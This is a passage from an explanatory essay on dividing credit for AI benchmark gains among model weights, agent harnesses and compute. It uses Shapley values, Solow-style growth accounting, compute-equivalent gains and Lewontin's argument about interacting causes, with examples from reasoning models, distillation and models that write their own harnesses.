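Additivity keeps the shares the same when a tester multiplies every score by the same number, for example by reporting proportions instead of percentages, but a nonlinear conversion can change them. For the upgrade from Qwen in Goose to Sol in OpenClaw, the difference happens to be negligible, and the model's share is 64% on either scale.

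The decomposition is less reliable when scores are near 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with its adapter. The Shapley values for this gain are 11.5 points for the weights and 38.7 for the harness, so the weights account for 23% of the gain.

A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score to do the calculation. The benchmark can't distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, but the weights' share is 30% with the first and 35% with the second.

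Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, deal with a similar difficulty in banking, where they try to find which parts of a bank's forecast caused its errors in predicting loan losses. One of their methods uses logarithms, which fail when an actual loss is zero, so they replace the zero with a tiny number and recommend trying several such numbers to see whether the answer changes.

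When quantities multiply together, dividing a change in proportion to logarithms often gives results close to the Shapley values. Mei and Lin describe a company that forecasts sales of 16 units at $2 each and actually sells 10 units at $1 each, so the forecast is $22 too high. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the error to price and $6 to volume, while correcting the volume first assigns $10 to price and $12 to volume. The Shapley values are $13 for price and $9 for volume. Dividing the error in proportion to the logarithms of the forecast-to-actual ratios, 2 for price and 1.6 for volume, gives $13.11 and $8.89.

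Changing the scale can change the interaction even when it barely changes the shares. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 27.5 points in ARC Prize's Standard harness but by only 1.9 points in the Provider Adapter. However, reasoning cut the shortfall from a perfect score by 42% in the Standard harness (from 64.8 to 37.3 points) and by 58% in the adapter (from 3.3 to 1.4). In log-odds, the gains are 1.13 in the Standard harness and 0.88 in the adapter, so most of the interaction disappears. Reasoning's Shapley share of the combined upgrade is 23% in points and 21% in log-odds.

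Percentage points are the better scale for someone who cares how many more tasks a system completes. Log-odds or the failure rate are better for someone who needs a system to be very reliable, since raising the success rate from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of the failures.

### Combinations that nobody can run

The formula needs a score for every combination, and some combinations can't be run. OpenAI's adapter works only with OpenAI's models, so nobody can run Argon in it. The ARC-AGI-3 calculation above avoids this problem by treating two companies' adapters as one harness. *Harness-Bench* has no multimodal scores for three of its ten models, so credit for an upgrade from one of them can't be divided on those tasks. An older model's context window may also be too small for the harness. Claude Code's 16,600-token preamble, for example, wouldn't fit in an 8,000-token context window.

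A single missing score can leave the Shapley values very uncertain. Suppose Yao and colleagues had never run Qwen in OpenClaw, and call the missing score x. The harness's Shapley value is then (x − 25.9 + 1.6)/2. Even if we assume that neither upgrade ever lowers the score, x could be anything from 25.9 to 73.1, so the harness's value could be anything from 0.8 to 24.4 points, and the model's anything from 22.8 to 46.4.

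Entering zero for a combination that can't run (x = 0) would make the harness's value about −12, as if OpenClaw had destroyed all of Qwen's ability. This may be reasonable if the question is what a user could do with that pair, but not if the pair failed only because nobody had written the connecting software.

Mei and Lin face missing data of this kind because a bank learns what fraction of a loan it loses only if the borrower defaults. For every other loan, they set the actual fraction equal to the forecast, so they attribute none of the error to the part of the forecast that predicts this fraction. This keeps the arithmetic exact, but that part's contribution is zero by convention and wasn't measured.

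Imitating the missing combination takes less work than building it, but the imitation may behave differently. *Agent That Matters* tested whether prompting could substitute for removing an agent from a team. The results did not match those from a real removal, and token use rose significantly. When a combination cannot be tested, it is more honest to report a range, such as 0.8 to 24.4, than a single Shapley value based on a guess.

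## Growth accounting: dividing progress over time

A Shapley decomposition needs a score for every combination of old and new components. Those scores rarely exist for progress over many years, because researchers seldom retrain a 2012 design with 2023 amounts of compute. Instead, they fit a formula that links performance to its inputs, then calculate how much of the growth in performance the measured inputs explain. Economists have divided economic growth this way since Robert Solow published the standard method in 1957.

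### Solow's residual

Solow's method treats a country's output as Y = A × F(K, L), where K is capital (such as machines and buildings), L is labour, and A is anything else that raises output. Over a short period,

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + β × growth of L

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and β is the corresponding percentage for labour. Statisticians can measure Y, K and L but not A, so they calculate the growth of A by subtraction and call it the residual.

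Suppose output grows by 5% in a year, capital by 6% and labour by 1.5%, with weights of one third for capital and two thirds for labour. Capital contributes 2 percentage points and labour contributes 1, which leaves a residual of 2.

The weights come from data on incomes. If competitive markets pay each unit of an input what the last unit adds to output, the owners of capital earn K × ∂Y/∂K in total. Their share of output is then (K/Y) × ∂Y/∂K, which equals α. The two weights add up to one if doubling both inputs exactly doubles output, a condition called constant returns to scale. Solow admitted in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* (2001) that using income shares as weights had made him uncomfortable even in 1957.

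The residual is wrong if these assumptions fail. If doubling both inputs more than doubles output, the true weights might be 0.4 and 0.8. The inputs would then explain 3.6 points of the same growth, and the residual would be 1.4. Hall (1989), in *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, tested the assumptions by checking whether shifts in demand affect the residual, which they shouldn't if the assumptions hold. They did in a great many industries, apparently because of increasing returns and market power.

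The residual also contains every input that nobody has measured. If better schooling meant that effective labour grew by 3% instead of 1.5%, labour would contribute 2 points and the residual would fall to 1. Solow describes decades of such corrections as "whittling away at the residual". The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance", as *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts.

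Even a perfectly measured residual wouldn't show what growth would have been without new technology. Solow points out that jet engines could not raise productivity until airlines bought jet aircraft. Growth accounting credits the aircraft to capital and the better engines to the residual, but the gain required both. New AI algorithms can similarly depend on large amounts of compute.

### Compute and algorithms in language models

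For language models, output is performance and the main measured input is training compute. Researchers usually call the residual algorithmic progress. The best-known early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who used results from about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and fitted a formula of this form:

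loss = (P/Nᵖ) × e^(−rt) + (Q/D^q) × e^(−st)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, t is the publication date, and the other letters are constants. The two exponential factors play the role of Solow's A. They account for whatever makes a later model better than an earlier one with the same N and D. Better training data counts as algorithmic progress, because the formula doesn't separate it from better use of the same data.

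Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by 22,000. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Multiplying the two gains gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute, of which actual compute accounts for 58% on a logarithmic scale.

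That percentage divides effective compute, not performance. The formula adds two terms, so the effect of each change on the loss depends on which changes come first. Ho and colleagues therefore used Shapley values, which gave 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to algorithms. The split depends on the starting model. The shares below are for the improvement up to GPT-3, which the study dates to 2021:

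| Starting model | Scale | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (an improved recurrent network), 2016 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (the design behind most current language models), 2018 | 93% | 7% |

Ho and colleagues think the algorithmic share fell mainly because spending on compute accelerated, and they found no clear sign that algorithms were improving more slowly.

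Algorithms and compute budgets improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho concedes that this assumption is false and reports an argument that it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the fall is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the training that follows the initial stage of predicting text.

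MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It tracks the model that reaches each capability level with the least training compute, so it measures how little compute a developer needs to match existing capabilities. With estimates this far apart, nobody can precisely divide progress between compute and algorithms.

### Algorithms that need scale

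An algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute the old algorithm would need to match it. Researchers often treat this gain as a fixed number, but it can grow with compute. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is kC^(−a) with the old algorithm and mC^(−b) with the new one, where C is training compute. The new algorithm matches the old one when it uses compute C′ such that mC′^(−b) = kC^(−a). Solving for C′ gives

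gain = C/C′ = (k/m)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If a is 0.06 and b is 0.08, the gain grows as C^0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small LSTMs and transformers. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. They also removed several improvements made to transformers since 2017, such as better ways of encoding word position. Those improvements helped by about the same factor at every scale tested.

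They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The total gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold, and two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and replacing an earlier rule for balancing model size against data with the Chinchilla rule contributed a factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms might be only about 20-fold.

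With these figures, the division of credit depends on which change comes first. One example is the move from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, with progress measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each result. If compute grows first, it adds 6.1 orders of magnitude and the algorithms then add 3.5. If the algorithms change first, they add 1.3 and compute then adds 8.3. The algorithms' share is about 37% in the first case and 13% in the second, and their Shapley share, the average of the two, is 25%.

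Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithmic progress would have looked slower without the boom in data centres. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that it would have looked far slower, but they depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least five orders of magnitude below the compute budgets to which the results are extrapolated.

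The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The gain of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

Gains from separate algorithms can't simply be multiplied, either. Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements one at a time on small models. Multiplying those gains gives a combined factor of 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9.

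Patel and Han (2026) split the residual further with a crossed experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on the combinations of seven public training recipes and seven public collections of text from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes 3.7. Most of what earlier studies called algorithmic progress may therefore have been better data, at least for small models. Larger models may benefit less from careful data selection because they have room to learn from lower-quality text as well.

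Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because separate effects for data and recipe explain 88% of the variation in scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. Independent gains would multiply to a factor of about 44, but changing both together gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

### Frontier models and efficient models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, covered far more models and allowed developers to differ in skill. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted

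log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title, and the model effect is whatever remains.

Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, developers 14% and release period about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences to training compute. The two results are compatible because the full set includes many small models that differ in design and fine-tuning, while the leading models stand out mostly for their very large training runs.

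Their comparison of two leading models works much like Solow's method. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period, scored 30.2% after correction for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, scored 84.6%. The second column compares the smallest models from major developers that reached 15% at the start and end of the period. All figures are changes in log-odds.

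| | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the best models, training compute accounts for more than the whole gain. GPT-4.5 used 3.7 orders of magnitude more of it than Llama 2 70B, and 3.7 × 0.79 gives the 2.9 in the table. GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model of its date, which offsets the other improvements. Among the small models, training compute fell by a factor of 50, and better methods made up for the loss.

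The frontier result relies on outside estimates of the compute companies used for unpublished training runs. If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the estimated amount and the weight of 0.79 stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most uncertain estimates and still found that scale was the main driver at the frontier.

None of these studies measures the harness. Ho and colleagues exclude methods that improve a model after its main training, Gundlach and colleagues place harnesses outside their scope, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test that models usually answer without tools. Mertens and colleagues also leave out reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) because they had no data on inference compute. In the notation v(w, h, c), these studies all divide credit within w, so the 80–90%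 figure doesn't measure how much a harness contributes to an agent.

Leaving out the harness can also distort the residual. If researchers test newer models in better harnesses but explain the scores using only training compute and release date, the period effect includes the gain from the harnesses. That gain would look like algorithmic progress even if the new harnesses would have helped the old models just as much. OpenAI's rise on ARC-AGI-3 would cause this problem because it combined new models with a change of harness.

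### Putting harness gains in units of training compute

The compute-equivalent gain can also describe improvements made after training, including better harnesses. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
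3. Estimate C′, the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The scores came from published papers, so the gains could often be given only as lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat the unenhanced GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

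Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute, but some methods used far more inference compute:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
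| An agent harness called LATS | over 10 on a programming test | about 80 times |
| A second model choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

These numbers are for models from 2023 and earlier. Current models already reason step by step and use tools, so adding the same enhancements would improve them much less.

The unit makes an enhancement's gain look huge on any task where more training compute barely helps, and this weakness matters more than the age of the data. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds s points to a benchmark score, an enhancement that adds g points has a gain of 10^(g/s). A 5-point improvement therefore has a gain of 3.2 when s is 10 and 316 when s is 2. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and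 colleagues warn that an enhancement with a gain of 5 may be less useful overall than five times the training compute, which improves performance on a wide range of tasks.

A compute-equivalent gain also does not show which of the three inputs produced it. The LATS figure reflects both a new harness and 80 times the inference compute, and Toolformer's reflects both new tools and changed weights. The same ambiguity led to a dispute over reasoning models.

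### How much of a reasoning model's gain comes from longer reasoning?

Developers make a reasoning model by training an existing model further with reinforcement learning. The new model does better partly because its weights have changed and partly because it writes far more tokens before it answers. The split matters because the extra tokens add to the cost of every use.

In August 2025, Ho and Berg estimated the total benefit in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted a curve from training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models and used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Results on other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10 times.

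Ho and Berg also tried to divide the gain between training and longer reasoning. They compared three systems: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it on. Moving to the newer model seemed to give about half of the compute-equivalent gain on a logarithmic scale, and switching on extended thinking seemed to give the other half. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each half is a factor of about 3.2.

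This comparison doesn't fully separate training from inference compute. Ho and Berg note that the new model writes two to three times as many tokens as the old one even without extended thinking, so the half of the gain attributed to training partly comes from extra inference compute.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used the same data to correct for this. Ord plotted the new model's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, fitted a straight line, and measured how far the older model fell below it. That gap is the benefit of training when both models write the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which uses up to 30 times as many tokens. The last column, which is not Ord's, shows how the result changes under a different assumption.

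| Test | Gain from training, in points | Gain from longer reasoning, in points | Longer reasoning's share | Its Shapley share if the older model can't use extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% | 31% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% | 46% |

Much of the disagreement with Ho and Berg comes from how they classify the longer ordinary answers. On the MATH test, a 30-fold increase in tokens adds 28 points, so Ord's line rises by about 6 points for a doubling and 9 for a tripling. The new model writes longer answers even with extended thinking switched off. If those points are therefore credited to training, its share rises from 18% to between 34% and 44%. Much of the remaining gap between that share and one half may come from the units, since Ho and Berg divide training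 compute on a logarithmic scale and Ord divides points.

Ord's percentages also depend on the order of the two changes. On the MATH test, Ord changes the weights first, which adds 6 points, and then the number of tokens, which adds 28. The opposite order would start by giving the older model 30 times as many tokens, but neither analysis has a score for that system. If the extra tokens would add x points to the older model's score, the Shapley share of longer reasoning is the average of x and 28, divided by the total gain of 34 points, or (x + 28)/68.

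If the older model couldn't use extra tokens at all, x would be zero. Adding inference compute first would then contribute nothing, and the new weights would add all 34 points. The Shapley share of longer reasoning would be 14/34, or 41%, and that of training would be 59%. If the older model benefited from extra tokens as much as the new one, x would be 28 and Ord's 82% would hold in either order.

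A value of zero for x is a limiting case rather than a realistic estimate, because a harness could probably raise the older model's score somewhat by running it on each problem many times and taking the most common answer. But x is probably well below 28, because reinforcement learning taught the new model to reason productively for so long. Ord likewise describes longer reasoning as something the training makes possible.

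The relevant percentage therefore depends on the decision. A user who has the new model but won't pay for longer reasoning keeps only 6 of the 34 points, so Ord's 82% is the relevant figure for that user. A developer deciding whether to do the extra training should consider what the older model could achieve with the same number of tokens, because if x is zero, skipping the training loses all 34 points.

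Ord's estimate also assumes, as Ho and Berg do, that Anthropic built Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the new model had other improvements, reinforcement learning contributed less than the 6 points. On the AIME test, a straight line exaggerates the share of longer reasoning because scores can't fall below zero, although Ord found that longer reasoning still accounted for most of the gain when he used curved lines. Most importantly, the analysis compares only one pair of models, from 2024 and 2025, so it can't show how much of the progress between later generations of reasoning models came from longer reasoning.

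In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Greenblatt objects to that wider conclusion. AI systems now use more compute per task partly because they do larger tasks, which also take people longer. Greenblatt therefore proposes comparing the AI's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task.

Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5. A newer model does a ten-hour task for $50. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but it is still 5% of the human cost, and this kind of progress could continue without making AI less competitive. If the newer model instead does a one-hour task that the old one failed, and does it for $50, the cost has risen to 50% of the human cost. Developers can't repeat that increase many times before a person becomes cheaper.

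Greenblatt expects a given model's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, beyond which each further gain takes much more compute. Where answers are easy to check, for example, eight times the compute might only double the length of task a model can do, making the model four times as expensive relative to a person. Better models would extend the range over which cost stays proportional. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article's graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they aren't evidence of which kind of progress was more common.

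The objection mostly doesn't affect Ord's three results. Each test has a fixed set of questions, so the human cost of answering them stayed the same while the number of tokens rose up to 30-fold, which is inference scaling by Greenblatt's definition. The objection does apply when someone uses those percentages to explain why AI agents can now do longer tasks, because the size of the tasks has also changed.

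Prices complicate the comparison further. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the cost per use can be significant in the short run, but argues that this cost doesn't last because the price of reaching a given capability level falls quickly. If the price falls because newer models reach the same score with fewer tokens, a gain that first required more inference compute later becomes a gain from better weights. An analyst would then divide the credit differently in the first year than in the third.

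## When credit cannot be divided

The Shapley value and growth accounting both give each input a share of the result. But according to an old argument from the debate over genes and environment, some joint results cannot be divided into shares. Credit is also harder to divide when one input produces another, as when a model writes its own harness.

### Results with no natural shares

Suppose two hoses fill a pool, one delivering 300 litres and the other 200. The first hose contributed 60% of the water, and would have delivered the same amount whatever the second one did. Now suppose a single hose runs at 10 litres a minute for 50 minutes. Nobody can divide the 500 litres between the flow rate and the running time, because every litre needed both.

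The biologist Richard Lewontin made the same point about heredity. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can credit each by counting his bricks. If one lays bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar.

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

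1. An input has a natural share of a result only if it contributes an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs.
2. When inputs interact, what each one adds does depend on the others.
3. So inputs that interact have no natural shares of their joint result.

The second premise is close to a definition of interaction, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) uses Newtonian mechanics as an example of causes that do contribute separately. Gravity and an electric force would each give a particle a definite acceleration alone, and the particle's actual acceleration is the vector sum of the two. Sober also distinguished how much a cause contributed from whether it made a difference. The flow rate made a difference to the pool, since the pool would hold 250 litres less at 5 litres a minute, but that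 doesn't make 250 litres the flow rate's share.

Analysis of variance appears to avoid the problem by dividing the differences among systems instead of the result itself. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population sampled. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation. In *Harness-Bench*, the four scores of Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol in Goose and OpenClaw have a standard deviation of 19.0 points. If everyone used Goose, only the model would vary, but the standard deviation would rise to 22.8. It would fall to 7.4 if everyone used OpenClaw instead.

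Lewontin allows one exception, when the inputs' effects simply add up. Each difference is then the same in every combination, so the choice of sample does not matter.

### Which AI results nearly add up

Some comparisons of harnesses come close to this exception. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from a general harness to one that debugs its own code consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. It is therefore reasonable to credit that harness with an improvement without naming the model. On GAIA, a similar switch helped some models and hurt others, so the harness had no single effect there.

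The expected number of successes is the chance of success per attempt times the number of attempts, just as the water from a hose is its flow rate times its running time. If the weights and harness give a 2% chance of success per attempt and the compute budget allows 50 attempts, the system will average one success. That success cannot be divided into a share due to the 2% chance and a share due to the 50 attempts.

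As a rule of thumb, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) counts each order of magnitude of inference compute as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. Under this rule the contributions of the two kinds of compute also multiply, but they add on a logarithmic scale, so growth from a baseline can be divided between them. If both grow tenfold, pre-training accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute on that scale.

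Other interactions are stronger than multiplication. In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, two kinds of training. One used examples of solved tasks from other harnesses. The other, called rehearsal, spelled out the steps of each task, so the model only had to practise carrying them out in the target harness. The table shows the model's success in that harness on a benchmark of multi-step tool use.

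| | No rehearsal | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| No task examples | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| Task examples | 8.5% | 58.8% |

Each kind of training lowered the score when used alone, but together they raised it by 14.2 points. The interaction is 62.4 points, more than four times the whole gain. The Shapley values are −4.9 points for the task examples and 19.1 for rehearsal. The examples add 26.3 points to a model also trained with rehearsal, but someone who looked only at their Shapley value would conclude that they do harm. The reversal is unusually sharp on this benchmark. On a set of reasoning puzzles, each kind of training added about 2 points alone, and the two together added 19.

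A defender of the Shapley value can accept the whole argument and still use the averaging rule as a convention. People who share a taxi have to split the fare even if nothing about the journey determines the right split, so it helps to agree on a rule beforehand. Similarly, two laboratories can compare their results if they both use the Shapley rule with the same baseline, scale and list of inputs.

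This is a good reply as long as readers understand that the rule is a convention, not a finding. With two inputs, the rule only decides how to divide the interaction between them. Any sensible rule gives nearly the same shares when the interaction is small, but when it is several times the total gain, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the shares mostly reflect the choice of rule. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should therefore publish the interaction as well.

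### Training a model inside a harness

So far the inputs have been separate things that someone combines. When one input helps to produce another, credit can be hard to divide even if the result is additive. In Lewontin's example, a gene affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and incomes differ as a result. An analysis of variance would classify economic success as heritable, even though the income differences depend on employers' discrimination.

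When a model is trained inside a harness, the harness affects the weights. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 3.8% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's Codex harness and 34.6% in Qwen Code. A tester would credit the harness with the 30.8-point difference. They then used reinforcement learning on 293 other programming tasks to train one copy of the model in each harness. The Codex copy reached 26.4% in Codex and the Qwen Code copy reached 35.2% in Qwen Code, narrowing the gap to 8.8 points.

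Before the model was trained in Codex, it scored 3.8% in that harness. Switching to another harness would have added 30.8 points, while training the model in Codex added 22.6. The first gain would be credited to the harness and the second to the weights, although both changes address much the same problem, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Codex's unfamiliar tools and formats.

The new weights may work well only in the harness used to train them. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on successful runs from one harness, its success rate in another harness with a different format for tool calls fell from 33.5% to 0.1%. *CoTrace* (2026) reports a similar problem in a project that developed a model and its harness together. After supervised training, the model solved 24.7% of another set of programming tasks in an independent harness, 10 percentage points less than before. It solved 35.0%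 in the harness developed with it. Someone who tested the model only in the independent harness would have concluded that the training had made it worse.

Developers can limit this damage. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on examples from three harnesses largely prevented the collapse, and reinforcement learning in a single harness didn't cause it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's technical report, cites the risk of tying strategies to one harness as a reason to train across many small ones.

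Such training does not always make the harness less important. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used two methods to train Qwen3-8B on runs from four harnesses. The two resulting versions gained an average of 0.5 and 0.8 points in those harnesses, but the best and worst harness still differed by 7.1 points. Neither version improved significantly in a fifth harness not used in training.

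Commercial developers may get more from fitting the model and harness to each other. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, but they can't tell from their data whether this explains the pair's strong results.

### Turning long reasoning into weights

Distillation can also train the gains from inference compute into the weights. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program whose training Forethought describes. Its neural network estimated, for a given position, which moves were promising and who would win. A search program called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations and found better moves than the network could alone. The developers trained the network to predict the search program's choices and the winners of the resulting games, then repeated the process with the improved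 network.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the full system had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, without search, was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one, so the 2,130-point difference implies odds of about 200,000 to one.

In each round of training, the improvement from search first counts as a gain from inference compute. Once the network has learned to make some of the same moves without search, that part of the improvement counts as a gain from better weights. Switching off search in the finished system shows that search still adds 2,130 points, but not how much it contributed to the other 3,055, even though the network learned its moves from games played with search.

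A language model could follow the same route. In an invented example, an old model scores 40% with short answers and 60% with long reasoning. Its developer trains a new model on the conclusions of that reasoning, and the new model scores 55% with short answers. Comparing the old model's two scores credits inference compute with 20 points. Comparing the two models' short answers credits the weights with 15 points, even though that gain depended on the old model's long reasoning. Forethought's essay, from early 2025, treats repeated distillation in language models as a possibility that might stall quickly.

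The same compute can also be counted as either inference or training, depending on its use. Long reasoning that a user pays for is inference compute, but a developer who runs the same reasoning to produce training examples will normally count it as training compute.

### Models that write harnesses

Weights can contribute to a result by producing a better harness. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models improve a harness that began with little more than a shell. Each model read records of failed runs, rewrote the code and tested it, for up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then attempted 448 new tasks in each finished harness.

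DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 29.7 in the original harness, 35.9 in the one that Gemma-4-31B wrote, and 46.3 in the one that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. It scored 47.5 with a combination of specialised harnesses built by people. Most of Sol's improvement came from search tasks, for which it built tools to find web pages and strip out irrelevant code. Sol's run cost more than $500. Each model that wrote a harness had only one run, so small differences between their results may be due to chance.

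Because the working model never changed, an ordinary comparison attributes all 16.6 points of Sol's improvement to the harness. But 10.4 of those points came from replacing Gemma with Sol as the author, and therefore from the author's weights and the inference compute it used. Neither appears in v(w, h, c) when w and c describe only the system doing the tasks.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) found in *HarnessOpt-Bench* that newer models can write much better harnesses. They measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each model's harness closed. On questions about office documents, this share rose from 3% to 49% over five successive GPT releases. The original score was 34.1%, so the same model would score about 36% when run in the oldest release's harness and 66% in the newest one's.

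The harness the author model works in also affects the result. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 49% of the gap in Codex and 29% in OpenCode. Across the benchmark, changing the author model shifted the share of the gap closed by 14.2 percentage points on average, and changing its harness shifted it by 7.9.

The credit becomes most ambiguous when one model is both author and worker. Huang and colleagues tried this with GLM-5.2:

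| Working model | Original harness | Harness written by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 48.4 |

Someone who starts with Qwen in the original harness and obtains GLM-5.2 can raise the score by 34.5 points. The Shapley method assigns 63% of this gain to the weights and 37% to the harness, treating the separate harnesses that GLM-5.2 wrote for each working model as one. But because GLM-5.2 wrote the harnesses, the person needs only its weights and some compute, so access to GLM-5.2 makes the entire gain possible.

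The harness arguably still deserves separate credit, because other models can use it. *MemoHarness* (2026) ran six other models in a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex, without further changes. All six improved, by 3.8 to 23.3 percentage points. Someone who copied that harness would get those gains without access to GPT-5.3-Codex.

An improved harness can also replace inference compute. In *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), eight rounds of harness improvement raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success on a set of browser tasks only from 92.5% to 93.1%, but cut tokens per task by 47%. This saving excludes the compute used to rewrite the harness, and it was measured on the same tasks on which the harness was improved.

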